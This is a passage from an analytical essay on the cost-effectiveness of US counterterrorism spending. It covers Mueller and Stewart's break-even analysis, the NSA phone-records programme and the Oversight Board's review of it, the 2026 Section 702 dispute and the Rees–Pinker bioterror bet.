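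Mueller and Stewart point out that Britain spends about half as much on homeland security as the United States in proportion to its size, yet has had about the same number of terrorism deaths a year since 2001. But Britain has far fewer people, so the risk to each person was higher. By their own figures, the yearly risk from 2002 to 2016 was one in 11.8 million in the United Kingdom and one in 39 million in the United States. The comparison certainly does not show that American spending is useless, though the two countries differ in too many ways for it to show that the spending works.

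Insurance prices are similarly weak evidence. In 2009 a typical American firm paid $9,541 a year to insure a $303 million property against terrorism, which implies a yearly chance of less than one in 30,000 that terrorists would destroy it. Mueller and Stewart asked why the Department of Homeland Security could not estimate risks if insurers could. However, the federal government had agreed to help insurers with large terrorism losses, so the price is a poor measure of catastrophic risk.

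Some measures did pass the test. The FBI was spending about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism in the early 2010s. Mueller and Stewart calculated that if this spending removed 90% of the risk, it would pay for itself if an attack like September 11 would otherwise happen once every 60 years. They also thought stronger cockpit doors were probably worth the money. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism work, but seemed to reduce the risk very little.

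### Terrorists, bathtubs and chairs

Mueller and Stewart are better known for a simpler argument, which is that Americans are more likely to drown in a bathtub than to die in a terrorist attack. Their 2018 figures include these:

| Hazard | Deaths a year | Yearly risk per person |
|---|---|---|
| Road accidents, US, 2014 | 33,736 | 1 in 9,500 |
| Terrorism, Northern Ireland, 1970–2015 | 38 | 1 in 52,000 |
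| Terrorism, US, 2001 | 2,982 | 1 in 101,000 |
| Drowning in a bathtub, US, 2011 | 431 | 1 in 725,000 |
| Terrorism, US, 1970–2016 | 74 | 1 in 4 million |
| Terrorism, US, 2002–2016 | 8 | 1 in 39 million |

The estimated American risk from terrorism depends heavily on which years are counted. In "Terrorists vs. Chairs", a 2016 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander objected to the choice of start date in a claim that falling furniture had killed as many Americans as terrorists had since September 11. Terrorists kill between five and ten Americans a year if the count starts on September 12, 2001, but about 200 a year if it starts two days earlier.

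He compared this to calculating Haiti's average earthquake deaths starting on January 13, 2010, the day after an earthquake killed about 100,000 people there. The average would be zero, and using it to argue against preparing for earthquakes would be a terrible mistake. Alexander saw no obviously fair starting date and suggested that an arbitrary block, such as the last fifty years, might be the best anyone could do.

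Over a period of about that length, terrorism looks ten times as dangerous as it does in the years after 2001, but still much less dangerous than bathtubs. Past attacks therefore don't reverse the comparison, whichever long period one chooses. But if 431 people drowned in bathtubs every year from 1970 to 2016, one more attack that killed about 17,000 people, only about six times as many as September 11, would have made the two totals equal.

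This is why Alexander cares so much about attacks that have not happened. Furniture kills people at a steady rate, and nobody expects it to kill millions at once. He passed on a friend's argument that the real danger in terrorism is a group that steals a nuclear weapon and kills three million people. One such attack per century would average 30,000 deaths a year, even if none had happened so far.

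The law professor Kenneth Anderson, in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism* (2017), discusses three objections by the journalist Justin Fox to comparing terrorism with household accidents. First, terrorism frightens people and threatens public order in a way that household accidents do not. Second, bathtubs are useful, unlike terrorists. Third, a few very large attacks dominate the total for terrorism, which is not true of household accidents. Fox compared the third problem to American house prices, which had not fallen nationally for more than fifty years before 2006. The risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff told him that people who look only at the average "are doing the analysis wrong".

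Mueller and Stewart answer the point about fear by including its economic costs in their estimates of losses. They put the total loss from the London bombings at $5 billion, including $400 million for the lives lost. Most of the total came from lost tourism and trade. They also doubt that fear changes behaviour for long. For years, about a quarter of Americans told pollsters that September 11 had permanently changed how they lived, but cinema audiences and holiday travel within the United States grew between 2000 and 2002. Flying fell, however, and took more than three years to recover. On the point about usefulness, they reply that diseases aren't useful either, yet hardly anyone funds research on a disease that kills six people a year.

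They are less convincing on large attacks. They argue that tornadoes can be analysed sensibly even though deaths can vary twentyfold from one year to the next. But long records give a fair idea of how bad a tornado season can be, whereas past attacks are a weaker guide to future ones because terrorists can seek more destructive weapons.

The journalist Jeffrey Goldberg made a similar point about intention, writing that bathtubs are not conspiring with one another to kill more Americans. Mueller and Stewart reply that terrorists in the West have shown little sign of learning. Since 2001 they have mostly used guns and bombs, as their predecessors did, and many of the bombs have failed. This is a good reason to expect similar attacks next year, but it is weaker evidence about the next fifty years.

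Anderson's main complaint is that relying on averages ends the analysis too early. If the central fact about terrorism is a yearly risk of one in four million, he asks, what security measure could survive scrutiny? Mueller and Stewart quote this question at the end of their article, evidently because they think few should. Anderson has a fair point about the bathtub comparison, but it does not apply to break-even analysis, which involves calculating how often a disaster would have to happen for a security measure to justify its cost and needs no average of past deaths.

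### The same calculation with a million deaths

Suppose an attack kills a million people, and value each life at $6.5 million. The loss of life alone comes to $6.5 trillion.

**$75 billion ÷ ($6.5 trillion × 0.45) = 0.026 attacks a year, or one in 39 years**

The new spending pays for itself if, without any security measures, terrorists would carry out such an attack once every 39 years. It stops 45% of these attacks, or about one every 87 years. Put another way, $75 billion a year is worth spending if it saves an average of about 11,500 lives a year.

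The $75 billion and the 45% come from the 2011 article, which gives no value for a life but prices 500 road deaths at $3.2 billion, or $6.4 million each. The 2014 article gives $6 million to $7 million per life and uses a 50% reduction instead of 45%, which changes 39 years to 43. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested counting a death from terrorism as twice as bad as other deaths, because people dread it more and have less control over it. This would change 39 years to 78.

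In 2018, Mueller and Stewart valued each life at $7.5 million and put all domestic counterterrorism spending, not just the increase, at $115 billion a year. On those figures, the whole programme would have to prevent an attack that would kill a million people once every 65 years to justify its cost.

These sums count only deaths. Deaths made up about a tenth of the $200 billion loss from the September 11 attacks. If the same were true of an attack that killed a million people, the total loss would be $65 trillion, and one such attack in 390 years would be enough to justify the spending. But $65 trillion is more than four years of American economic output at the time, so the damage could hardly grow in proportion to the deaths. Mueller and Stewart put the loss from a nuclear explosion in a crowded city at $5 trillion, including indirect losses, which is less than the $6.5 trillion used here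 for deaths alone. At $5 trillion, it would take one attack in 30 years to justify the spending.

Alexander's example narrowly passes the test. An average of 30,000 deaths a year is a loss of $195 billion, and 45% of that is $88 billion, slightly more than the new spending costs. A person who thinks terrorists would otherwise kill three million Americans once a century can therefore accept Mueller and Stewart's method and reject their conclusion.

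It is much harder to say whether such a frequency is realistic. No attack has ever killed a million people, but that does not rule out a yearly chance of 2.6%. Under the power law that Clauset and Woodard fitted to past attacks, however, an attack that large would happen somewhere in the world about once every 400,000 years. This case for the spending therefore depends almost entirely on believing that new weapons have changed the pattern, or soon will.

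### Would the money stop a large attack?

The calculation also assumes that the new spending is as good at stopping very large attacks as small ones. If most of it goes on guards, barriers and airport screening, it could reduce the risk of a million-death attack by far less than 45%.

| Reduction in the risk of a million-death attack | How often one would have to happen without security |
|---|---|
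| 45% | Every 39 years |
| 10% | Every 9 years |
| 1% | Every 10 months |

Myhrvold argues that the money is indeed going to the wrong place. He rates attacks on a logarithmic scale, like those used for earthquakes. An attack's magnitude is roughly the base-ten logarithm of its death toll, so each whole step means ten times as many deaths. September 11 rates M3.5. An M5.0 attack would kill about 100,000 people, and an M6.0 attack about a million.

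An M6.0 attack causes more than 300 times as many deaths as an M3.5 attack, though the two look fairly close on a scale like this. If an M6.0 attack is one three-hundredth as likely as another September 11, it accounts for about as many expected deaths.

Myhrvold calls the smaller attacks tactical and the larger ones strategic. He counts September 11 as tactical, along with the bombings in Madrid, London and Boston. He thinks the agencies concerned devote nearly all their staff and money to tactical terrorism and current wars, because officials have to deal with immediate problems.

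Myhrvold suggested that a first way to judge how seriously a government takes a problem is to find the most senior person who works on it full time. For nuclear war with another country, the United States has a chain of command, early-warning systems and thousands of people on duty at all hours. For strategic terrorism, he found no such person in 2013. Several agencies each had part of the job, and it was unclear who had the authority even to write a plan. He warned against appointing a figurehead, because a senior official with no organisation or power can make everyone else think the problem is being handled.

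Mueller and Stewart partly share this diagnosis. They too say that officials talk about nuclear explosions but spend most of the money on defences against much smaller attacks by amateurs. They add that nearly half of federal homeland security spending went to protecting what the government called critical infrastructure and key resources, although losing many of these would cause only minor inconvenience. They conclude that anyone who thinks a nuclear attack is dangerously likely should fund measures against that specific risk instead of tens of billions of dollars a year of general protection.

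An investigator who follows up a tip may uncover a plot of any size, whereas a guard protects only one building. If the FBI's $3 billion a year reduced the risk of a million-death attack by 10%, it would break even if such an attack would otherwise happen about once in 217 years, a yearly chance of less than half a percent. For the whole $75 billion to break even with the same reduction, the yearly chance would have to be more than 11%.

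Mueller and Stewart would cut most of the current spending, while Myhrvold wants an effort on the scale of the Cold War, costing hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps more. By the same arithmetic, every $100 billion a year would have to save about 15,000 lives a year on average, which is equivalent to preventing one M6.0 attack every 65 years. Myhrvold's argument for putting someone in charge holds even if his budget isn't justified, because better organisation would cost much less.

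### Exaggerated enemies and missing probabilities

Mueller and Stewart have two replies to people who fear very large attacks. The first is that officials and experts have repeatedly overestimated what terrorists can do. In 2002, American intelligence agencies thought there might be as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives in the country, but by 2005 the FBI had not found one true sleeper cell. They also cite Sageman's estimate that the core of al-Qaeda was fewer than 150 people.

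Forecasts of nuclear terrorism were no more accurate. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. Mueller and Stewart point out that at that rate there would have been a 91% chance of an explosion within eleven years, and none happened. The absence of an explosion is strong evidence against a chance of 20% a year, but much weaker evidence against 2% or 3% a year, which is all the break-even calculation requires.

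Their other reply is that estimating risk requires the likelihood of an attack as well as a frightening scenario. They searched the Department of Homeland Security's documents and found only one published figure for how much a measure reduced risk. They found no figures for the likelihood of an attack, only words such as "high" and "imminent". The department sometimes ranked possible targets by adding points, with up to 80 for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for likelihood. A place that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80 and rank above a place that was certain to be attacked but scored 70. If the department had multiplied by likelihood instead of adding it, the first place would have scored zero.

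A National Research Council committee spent nearly two years reviewing the department's methods and reported in 2010 that none, except those for natural disasters, was yet good enough to support the department's decisions. Mueller and Stewart see this as probability neglect that has become routine.

They apply their own standard to Cheney's one percent doctrine. To justify the new spending by the risk of a nuclear attack costing $5 trillion, the chance of terrorists successfully carrying one out would have to be at least 3.3% each year. At 1%, the $75 billion of spending would bring $22.5 billion of benefits, or 30 cents for each dollar.

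Mueller and Stewart's request for probabilities is reasonable, but it does not settle the matter in their favour. They consider a nuclear attack by terrorists very unlikely because of past failures and the difficulty of the task, but that is also a judgement. The result changes if the true chance is 4% instead of 1%, and nobody can measure it that precisely. It would be easier to find out which measures would work against a large attack, and the department could have done more of that. When Congress's auditors asked for a full study of the costs and benefits of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, the department agreed that the study would be useful but replied that it would put "significant burdens on agency resources". Mueller and Stewart thought the study would take a few skilled analysts a year at most.

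## The US phone-records programme: what bulk surveillance cost and what it found

Outsiders can seldom check officials' claims that a security programme has had secret successes. In 2013 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent, bipartisan federal agency, began reviewing one such programme, under which the National Security Agency (NSA) collected the telephone records of most Americans. The Board's five members had access to the secret evidence. Their *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States.

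### What the NSA collected

The NSA began collecting the records in late 2001 on the president's authority alone. From May 2006 it collected them under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side. The orders required certain telephone companies to hand over nearly all their call records every day. Each record listed the two numbers, the time of the call and its length, but not the callers' names or anything they said. The NSA kept the records for five years. This was bulk surveillance, which means collecting data on a whole population instead of on people already under suspicion.

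Before an analyst could search the records for a number, one of 22 officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had been in touch with 75 others, a single suspicious number would lead to 75 numbers at the first step, 5,625 at the second, and more than 400,000 at the third.

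The NSA started its searches from about 300 phone numbers in 2012. The Oversight Board calculated that, at that rate, a new system could put the full call histories of 1.5 million numbers into a separate database within a year. Analysts could search that database without any further suspicion. The court's rules set no time limit on keeping the data and required no log of who looked at it.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after September 11, let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to an investigation. The government argued that the whole country's call records were relevant because any of them might contain the links analysts wanted. It also relied on *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 Supreme Court decision that held that the Constitution does not protect the numbers people dial, since callers give them to the telephone company.

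Three of the Board's five members thought the programme broke the law. They argued that the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and that "relevant" set no limit if it covered every call in the country. They also objected that the companies had to supply new records each day, although the law covered only records they already held, and that the law authorised the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain them. The other two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, considered the government's reading of the law reasonable and pointed out that more than a dozen judges had accepted it. All five agreed that the programme was constitutional under existing precedent.

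The public learned of the programme on June 5, 2013, when The Guardian published a story based on documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The secret court had first approved the collection seven years earlier, but no judge of the court wrote an opinion explaining why it was legal until that August.

### Twelve success stories

After the leak, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism cases in which this programme or another, known as Section 702, had "contributed to a success story". Twelve involved the telephone records. The Board asked what the records had added in each case and whether investigators could have learned the same thing by requesting one suspect's records. The FBI can request those with a subpoena or a similar letter, without going to a judge, but it may wait days for a reply, and a company may have kept only 18 months of calls.

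| Case | How investigators found the suspects | What the bulk records added |
|---|---|---|
| Plot to bomb the New York subway, 2009 | Emails to an al-Qaeda courier whom the NSA was monitoring | A telephone number for an accomplice the FBI already knew about |
| Early plan to bomb the New York Stock Exchange, 2009 | Internet surveillance of an extremist in Yemen | Numbers the FBI also found by other means |
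| David Headley, who helped plan the 2008 Mumbai attacks | Other methods | Numbers the FBI also found by other means |
| Basaaly Moalin, who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab | An indirect link between his number and one in Somalia | The tip that led the FBI to investigate him again |
| Three further cases | Other methods | Numbers the FBI also found by other means |
| Five foreign plots | Other methods | Evidence that the plotters had no contacts in the United States |

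Moalin's was the strongest of the twelve cases for the programme, and it involved no planned attack. The FBI had investigated him before and closed the case for lack of information. His number was already linked to other open investigations, so agents might well have found him without the programme. It is also unclear why the NSA needed everyone else's records to find out who was in touch with the Somali number, since it was tracking that number.

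An appeals court later weakened even this example. Moalin and three other men had been convicted of sending or conspiring to send $10,900, according to Justia's *United States v. Moalin* (2020). The court ruled that the phone-records collection had violated the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and might have violated the Constitution, but it upheld the convictions because the collection had not tainted the trial evidence. If officials' public statements had suggested that it did, that impression was "inconsistent with the contents of the classified record", according to the court staff's summary of the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Moalin* (2020).

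Officials also argued that the programme could have prevented September 11. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man called Khalid, without knowing that he was in San Diego. He was Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, wrote that the programme "would likely have prevented 9/11". The Board answered that the NSA already had the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American telephone companies who was calling it. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had an American visa but did not tell the FBI. Mihdhar was even living with a long-time FBI informant. The Board's answer is convincing, because the agencies had most of the information they needed and failed to share it.

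Some officials compared the programme to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if nobody has broken in yet. The Oversight Board replied that the programme had given no warning of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the Times Square car bomb. Three misses are limited evidence that the programme didn't work, since an alarm that caught half of all such plots would still miss three in a row about one time in eight.

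Brand made a better version of this argument in her dissent. She thought the programme's usefulness might not be clear until another large plot appeared, when analysts would need to search several companies' old records within minutes. She opposed shutting it down before the government had an adequate replacement. She also feared that the country was swinging between "timidity and aggression", and would blame the agencies for their caution after the next attack. A few years without a major attack cannot refute an argument about rare disasters. But the Board had looked for any case, large or small, in which the programme's speed, its five years of records or its extra rings of contacts had produced a result that investigators could not otherwise have obtained, and found none. That is better evidence against the programme than the absence of a foiled catastrophe, since those advantages should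 sometimes help in ordinary cases too.

Cook objected that the majority gave too much weight to foiled attacks. She saw value in the "peace of mind" of knowing that a foreign plot has no American branch, which lets investigators spend their time elsewhere. She also stressed that analysts looked at less than 0.0001% of individuals' information. In a country of 300 million that is about 300 people, roughly the number of starting points in 2012, so her figure seems to leave out most of their contacts. Still, she agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, in its existing form, justified the risk to privacy. All five members wanted immediate changes, including an end to the third ring of contacts. According to the Cato Institute, a review group appointed by President Obama had already concluded that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks".

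### A smaller programme with the same problem

Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act. The telephone companies now kept the records, and the NSA could request those connected to a suspicious number, up to two steps of contact away. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's later report on the new programme, the NSA still received 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, the last covering more than 19 million telephone numbers. FCW reported that the 2018 records, some of them duplicates, came from targeting just 11 people.

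The new programme cost over $100 million in three years and led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. Setzer (2020) writes in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* that the FBI vetted somebody after one report and took no further action, and opened a foreign intelligence investigation after the other. At $6.5 million a life, the programme would have paid for itself by saving only 16 people, but there is no public evidence that it saved anyone. The NSA suspended it in early 2019 after repeated errors in the data, and the legal authority for it expired in March 2020.

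### Why searching everyone finds mostly innocent people

Even a much better search would flag mostly innocent people, because the base rate of plotters, meaning their share of the population, is so low. Suppose a country of 300 million people contains 300 plotters, or one in a million. A computer searches everyone's records and correctly flags 99% of the plotters, while wrongly flagging only 1% of innocent people. It would flag 297 plotters and about three million innocent people, so anyone flagged would have roughly a one in 10,000 chance of being a plotter.

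Being flagged by the test raises the odds that someone is a plotter by a factor of 100. But spending one day investigating each flagged person would occupy 12,000 investigators for a year. For half of the flagged people to be plotters, the test would have to flag only about one in a million innocent people, instead of one in a hundred.

An agency could run a second test on the people the first one flags. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, it would leave 294 plotters and 30,000 innocent people flagged. A third such test would leave 291 plotters and 300 innocent people. In practice the mistakes overlap. For example, a woman who often calls her family in Yemen will probably look suspicious on every test that uses telephone records.

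The National Research Council studied such methods for two years. In a 2008 passage that the Board quotes, it concluded that they work well against consumer fraud, but that detecting terrorist attacks in advance is much harder and "may not be possible at all". Fraud is common, so banks have plenty of examples to learn from, and a mistake may mean only a phone call for the customer.

The NSA's programme started its searches from a suspicious number, because a plotter's contacts are more likely than other people to be plotters. But this advantage shrinks quickly as the search widens. If one of a suspect's 75 direct contacts is an unknown accomplice, each contact has a one in 75 chance of being that person. If the accomplice is instead somewhere among the 420,000 or so numbers in the third ring (the contacts of contacts of contacts), the chance is one in 420,000, only a little more than twice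 the rate of plotters in the whole population.

### When more is at stake

A one in 10,000 chance may still be worth investigating if the plot is bad enough. On an expected-value view, a search is worth making when

**chance that the person is a plotter × harm the search would prevent > cost of the search**

Suppose that investigating a person costs $10,000, counting both the investigator's time and the intrusion, and always stops the plot if there is one. At $6.5 million a life, a plot that would kill ten people does $65 million of harm, so an investigation is worthwhile if the chance that the person is plotting is above one in 6,500. If the plot would kill 10,000 people, the chance only has to be above one in 6.5 million.

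| | Each plot would kill 10 | Each plot would kill 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance needed to justify a search | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 6.5 million |
| Chance that a flagged person is a plotter | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Worth investigating everyone flagged? | No | Yes |
| Innocent people flagged | 3 million | 3 million |

The bottom row is the same in both columns. Higher stakes make the searches more worthwhile, but they don't make any flagged person more likely to be guilty. They may justify discreetly checking three million people's records, but detaining those people would cost each of them far more than $10,000, and 9,999 out of 10,000 would have done nothing. Cheney's one percent doctrine had the same flaw.

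This reasoning can justify investigating everybody. In the right-hand column, even a person chosen at random has a one in a million chance of being a plotter, which is above the threshold, so the government would not need the computer to choose whom to investigate. Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about easy mass destruction leads to universal surveillance through similar reasoning.

But the table assumes that the number of plotters stays at 300 when each is a thousand times as dangerous. If such plotters are also a thousand times rarer, a flagged person's chance of being one falls to about one in ten million, and the searches are no longer worthwhile. Under the power law that Clauset and Woodard fitted to past attacks, attacks a thousand times as deadly are about 16,000 times as rare. The case for mass searches therefore needs evidence that new technology has changed this pattern, as does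 the case for the homeland security budget.

### Is there a balance to strike?

The calculation puts security and privacy on a single scale, and legal scholars disagree about whether this is right. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defended the approach in their 2007 book *Terror in the Balance*. They argued that a government should first adopt every measure that improves security without reducing liberty. After that, in their view, more of one means less of the other, and a sensible government will accept less liberty when the threat grows and restore it when the threat recedes. They wanted judges to defer to officials in an emergency, because officials know more and can act faster. They also doubted the common fears that panic makes governments overreact and that emergency powers never go away.

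Jeremy Waldron had criticised the image of balancing liberty against security in a 2003 essay, "Security and Liberty". As in his later criticism of Sunstein, his main concern was who bears the burden. Most people lose little when the police question members of a minority, so a majority that says it is giving up its liberty for security may be giving up the minority's liberty instead. He also pointed out that a stronger state is a danger to people, so adding to its powers can reduce their security as well as their liberty. He wanted evidence that giving up liberty would improve security, because after an attack people may support harsh measures simply to see something done.

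In *Nothing to Hide* (2011), the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove argued that people should judge a proposed limit on a security programme, such as a warrant requirement, by comparing the security lost with the privacy protected for everyone. In his view, people usually favour the programme because they weigh its whole benefit against one person's wish to keep a secret, even though the proposal is usually to add a rule, not to abolish the programme.

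The telephone programme supports Solove's point. The Board compared bulk collection with targeted requests and found almost no difference in security, so it had little security gain to weigh against the loss of privacy. Posner and Vermeule could accept this, since they too favour any change that protects liberty without reducing security. Their advice to defer to officials looks weaker, because officials had run the programme for twelve years before anyone published a serious test of it, and the test followed a leak. Still, some measures do work and have no less intrusive substitute. Waldron's and Solove's arguments don't remove the need to decide how much intrusion to accept from those measures.

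### Fear, misuse and new uses

A surveillance programme can change how people behave even if no analyst ever looks at their records, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In one lawsuit, twenty-two organisations filed statements that the telephone programme had made it harder to deal with their supporters in confidence. Greenpeace said it could no longer reassure people who contacted it. A group that campaigns for medical-record privacy reported a significant drop in calls from whistleblowers. In another case, the National Rifle Association compared the programme to a forced disclosure of its membership list.

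These groups had joined or supported lawsuits, so they had a reason to emphasise the damage, and the Oversight Board admitted that it could not measure the effect. But gun owners and environmentalists made the same complaint, which makes it somewhat more credible. Cook thought they were afraid of a programme that did not exist, because the NSA matched a number to a name only after finding grounds for suspicion. She was right about the rules, but a source who decides not to call a journalist may not know or trust them, and is reacting to what the government could do with the record.

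The Board found no sign that anyone at the NSA had deliberately misused the records, but it did find many accidents. The government had assured the secret court that its software would stop analysts from viewing numbers nobody had approved, but the court concluded in 2009 that the NSA's systems "were never adequately designed to comply". The government had deliberately abused surveillance before. In the 1970s a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, documented how it had used surveillance against domestic dissenters for decades, which led Congress to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

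Agencies also tend to find new uses for data they already have. The New York Times reported in 2013 that other agencies had pressed the NSA to share its data and tools for cases involving drugs, counterfeiting and copyright. The NSA mostly refused, but a later government could have changed the rules.

Cheap AI may increase the temptation to use such records for other purposes. According to McKenzie in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, the US Treasury receives about 4 million reports of suspicious financial activity a year and reads almost none of them, while the immigration agency ICE searches the database about a million times a year. ICE also investigates financial crime, so some of those searches fit the database's original purpose. But until recently, innocent people in such files had some protection because nobody had time to read them.

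### Section 702 in late 2026

Section 702 has outlasted the telephone programme and is much more useful. Congress added it to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets the agencies obtain the content of calls and emails from American companies without an individual court order if the target is a foreigner believed to be abroad. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats say the targets include spies, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders and hackers as well as terrorists. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. When an American writes to one of them, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can later search for it without a warrant.

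The evidence for the value of Section 702 is better than for the telephone records. Of the 54 success stories, 42 involved Section 702 alone, and it produced the emails that exposed the New York subway plot. In a separate report in July 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board judged it valuable. The government says that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, the summary of intelligence the president receives each day, relies on it, and according to an article published by Brookings, it "has saved lives". The 60% figure shows that analysts use the material heavily, but not how much of it they could have obtained in other ways, which is the test the telephone programme failed.

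The evidence also concerns surveillance of foreigners, while Congress is arguing mostly about searches for Americans. The FBI has searched Section 702 data for the communications of protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement. The FBI counted 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Supporters of the law attribute the drop since 2022 to stricter rules. The Brennan Center (2026) warned in testimony to Congress in January that the FBI had not tracked all its searches, so the true number might be much higher. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) reports that the two sides cannot agree on how to interpret the figures, even after Congress made 56 changes to the law in 2024.

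Courts also disagree about whether such searches require a warrant. In February 2025 a federal judge in New York became the first to hold that they do, and the case is on appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The secret court has ruled the other way four times, according to CSIS's *Section 702*. That paper argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. The comparison is imperfect, because people know that they are sending their tax returns to the government. A warrant rule would also protect only Americans. A foreigner who writes to a target would gain nothing from it, which is Waldron's point about who bears the burden of surveillance.

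The law lapsed on June 12, 2026, after members of both parties helped defeat a temporary extension, as ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported. The surveillance continues because the secret court approved another year of it in March, and the law lets existing orders run until they expire, on March 17, 2027.

In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore Section 702, warning that delay would put lives at risk. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill before January, when the new Democratic majority takes over and would probably reform it. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees also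 want to renew it before then, but that Senator Ron Wyden opposes doing so without major reforms. By November 18 negotiators had not decided whether to include it in the defence bill.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that if Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once the current approval expires. Each order would require probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The agencies could hardly show that for 350,000 people a year, so they would have to choose which targets matter most.

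## The Rees–Pinker bet: how well have such warnings predicted events?

Some people who warn of catastrophic attacks have named a date, so their predictions can be checked. The best-known case is a $400 bet made in 2017 between Martin Rees, the astronomer who imagined millions of fingers on the button of a doomsday machine, and Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who has written two books about long-run declines in violence, poverty and disease. According to *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article they wrote together, Rees predicted that a single case of bioterrorism or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, beginning no later than the end of 2020.

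Casualties did not have to be deaths, and the count would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, according to the writer Bob Ostertag. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, explains that Long Bets, the website that hosted the wager, requires even odds and sends the winnings to charity. These rules limit what the bet could show. Rees fervently hoped to lose, and someone in his position might stake $400 to draw attention to a danger he thought only 20% likely. Pinker's side made sense for anyone who put the chance below 50%. But even a 20% chance of a million casualties would justify a great deal of spending, so Pinker could win without refuting Rees's worry.

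### What each man argued

Rees argued mainly from the size of the capable population. He expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. In a statement that the science writer Matt Ridley quotes, he worried about terrorist groups and "individual weirdos with the mindset of the people who now design computer viruses". He thought governments would enforce rules on biotechnology about as well as they enforce drug laws. He accepted Pinker's evidence that life had been improving, but compared this trend to the financial markets, where one sudden loss can wipe out years of gains.

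Pinker agreed that wars and pandemics have heavy-tailed distributions, but he argued that the willing fraction and the chance of success are both small. In his view, few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still also have the knowledge, skill and discipline to cause it on a large scale. Complex plots tend to fail because of accidents, incompetence, defection or surveillance. He also thought that people keep predicting doom, however often they are wrong, because audiences reward pessimists for seeming responsible and dismiss optimists as naive.

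Rees could be right that many people were capable of such an attack, even if Pinker was right that few were willing. Pinker also argued that the odds are against any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened before. This rule works well for a bet lasting three or four years but less well over longer periods. Someone using it before 2001 would have wrongly bet against an attack like September 11.

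### How Covid-19 left the bet open

According to Ridley's figures, Covid-19 had caused at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. That was far more than the bet required, but Rees had worded it to exclude natural pandemics. He used "bioerror" to mean an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. If the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began, the pandemic would have been a bioerror and Rees would have won.

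When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had passed naturally from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But neither man thought he could dismiss a laboratory leak, and they immediately agreed to wait. In 2022 they adopted a question from the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven listed public health agencies had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The question resolved as "No", so Pinker won.

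Under this rule, the outcome depended on what the agencies said publicly, and their silence counted in Pinker's favour. Ridley, who argues for a laboratory leak, reviewed the list shortly before the deadline. Eight of the agencies had taken no position. He thought the Chinese agency and the World Health Organization would never blame a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England no longer existed. The Spectator's *Wuhan wager* reports that a US congressional subcommittee concluded that a laboratory accident was the most likely origin, but the subcommittee was not on the list.

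Pinker won the bet even though he thought the event he had bet against had probably happened. He told Ridley that he put the chance of a leak at about 60%, and Rees also thought the odds had moved in that direction. In *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) explained that a scientist should keep revising a belief as evidence arrives, whereas a bet needs a fixed test and a deadline. He wrote that his victory "does not resolve the scientific question". He was right, and the question would also have remained unresolved if two agencies had spoken up and Rees had won.

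### Accidents and attacks

Even a proven leak would have been little evidence about terrorism. An accident can happen without anyone wanting to do harm, so it provides no evidence about what fraction of people are willing to. Leaks and terrorism also call for different remedies. To prevent leaks, Rees and Pinker both supported better security and independent monitoring at laboratories that study deadly diseases.

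If the bet had covered only terrorism, Pinker would have won easily, because no deliberate release caused anything close to a million casualties. But the period was so short that even if the chance of such an attack had been 5% a year, the chance of none between the bet and its deadline would have been over 80%.

### Three more forecasts

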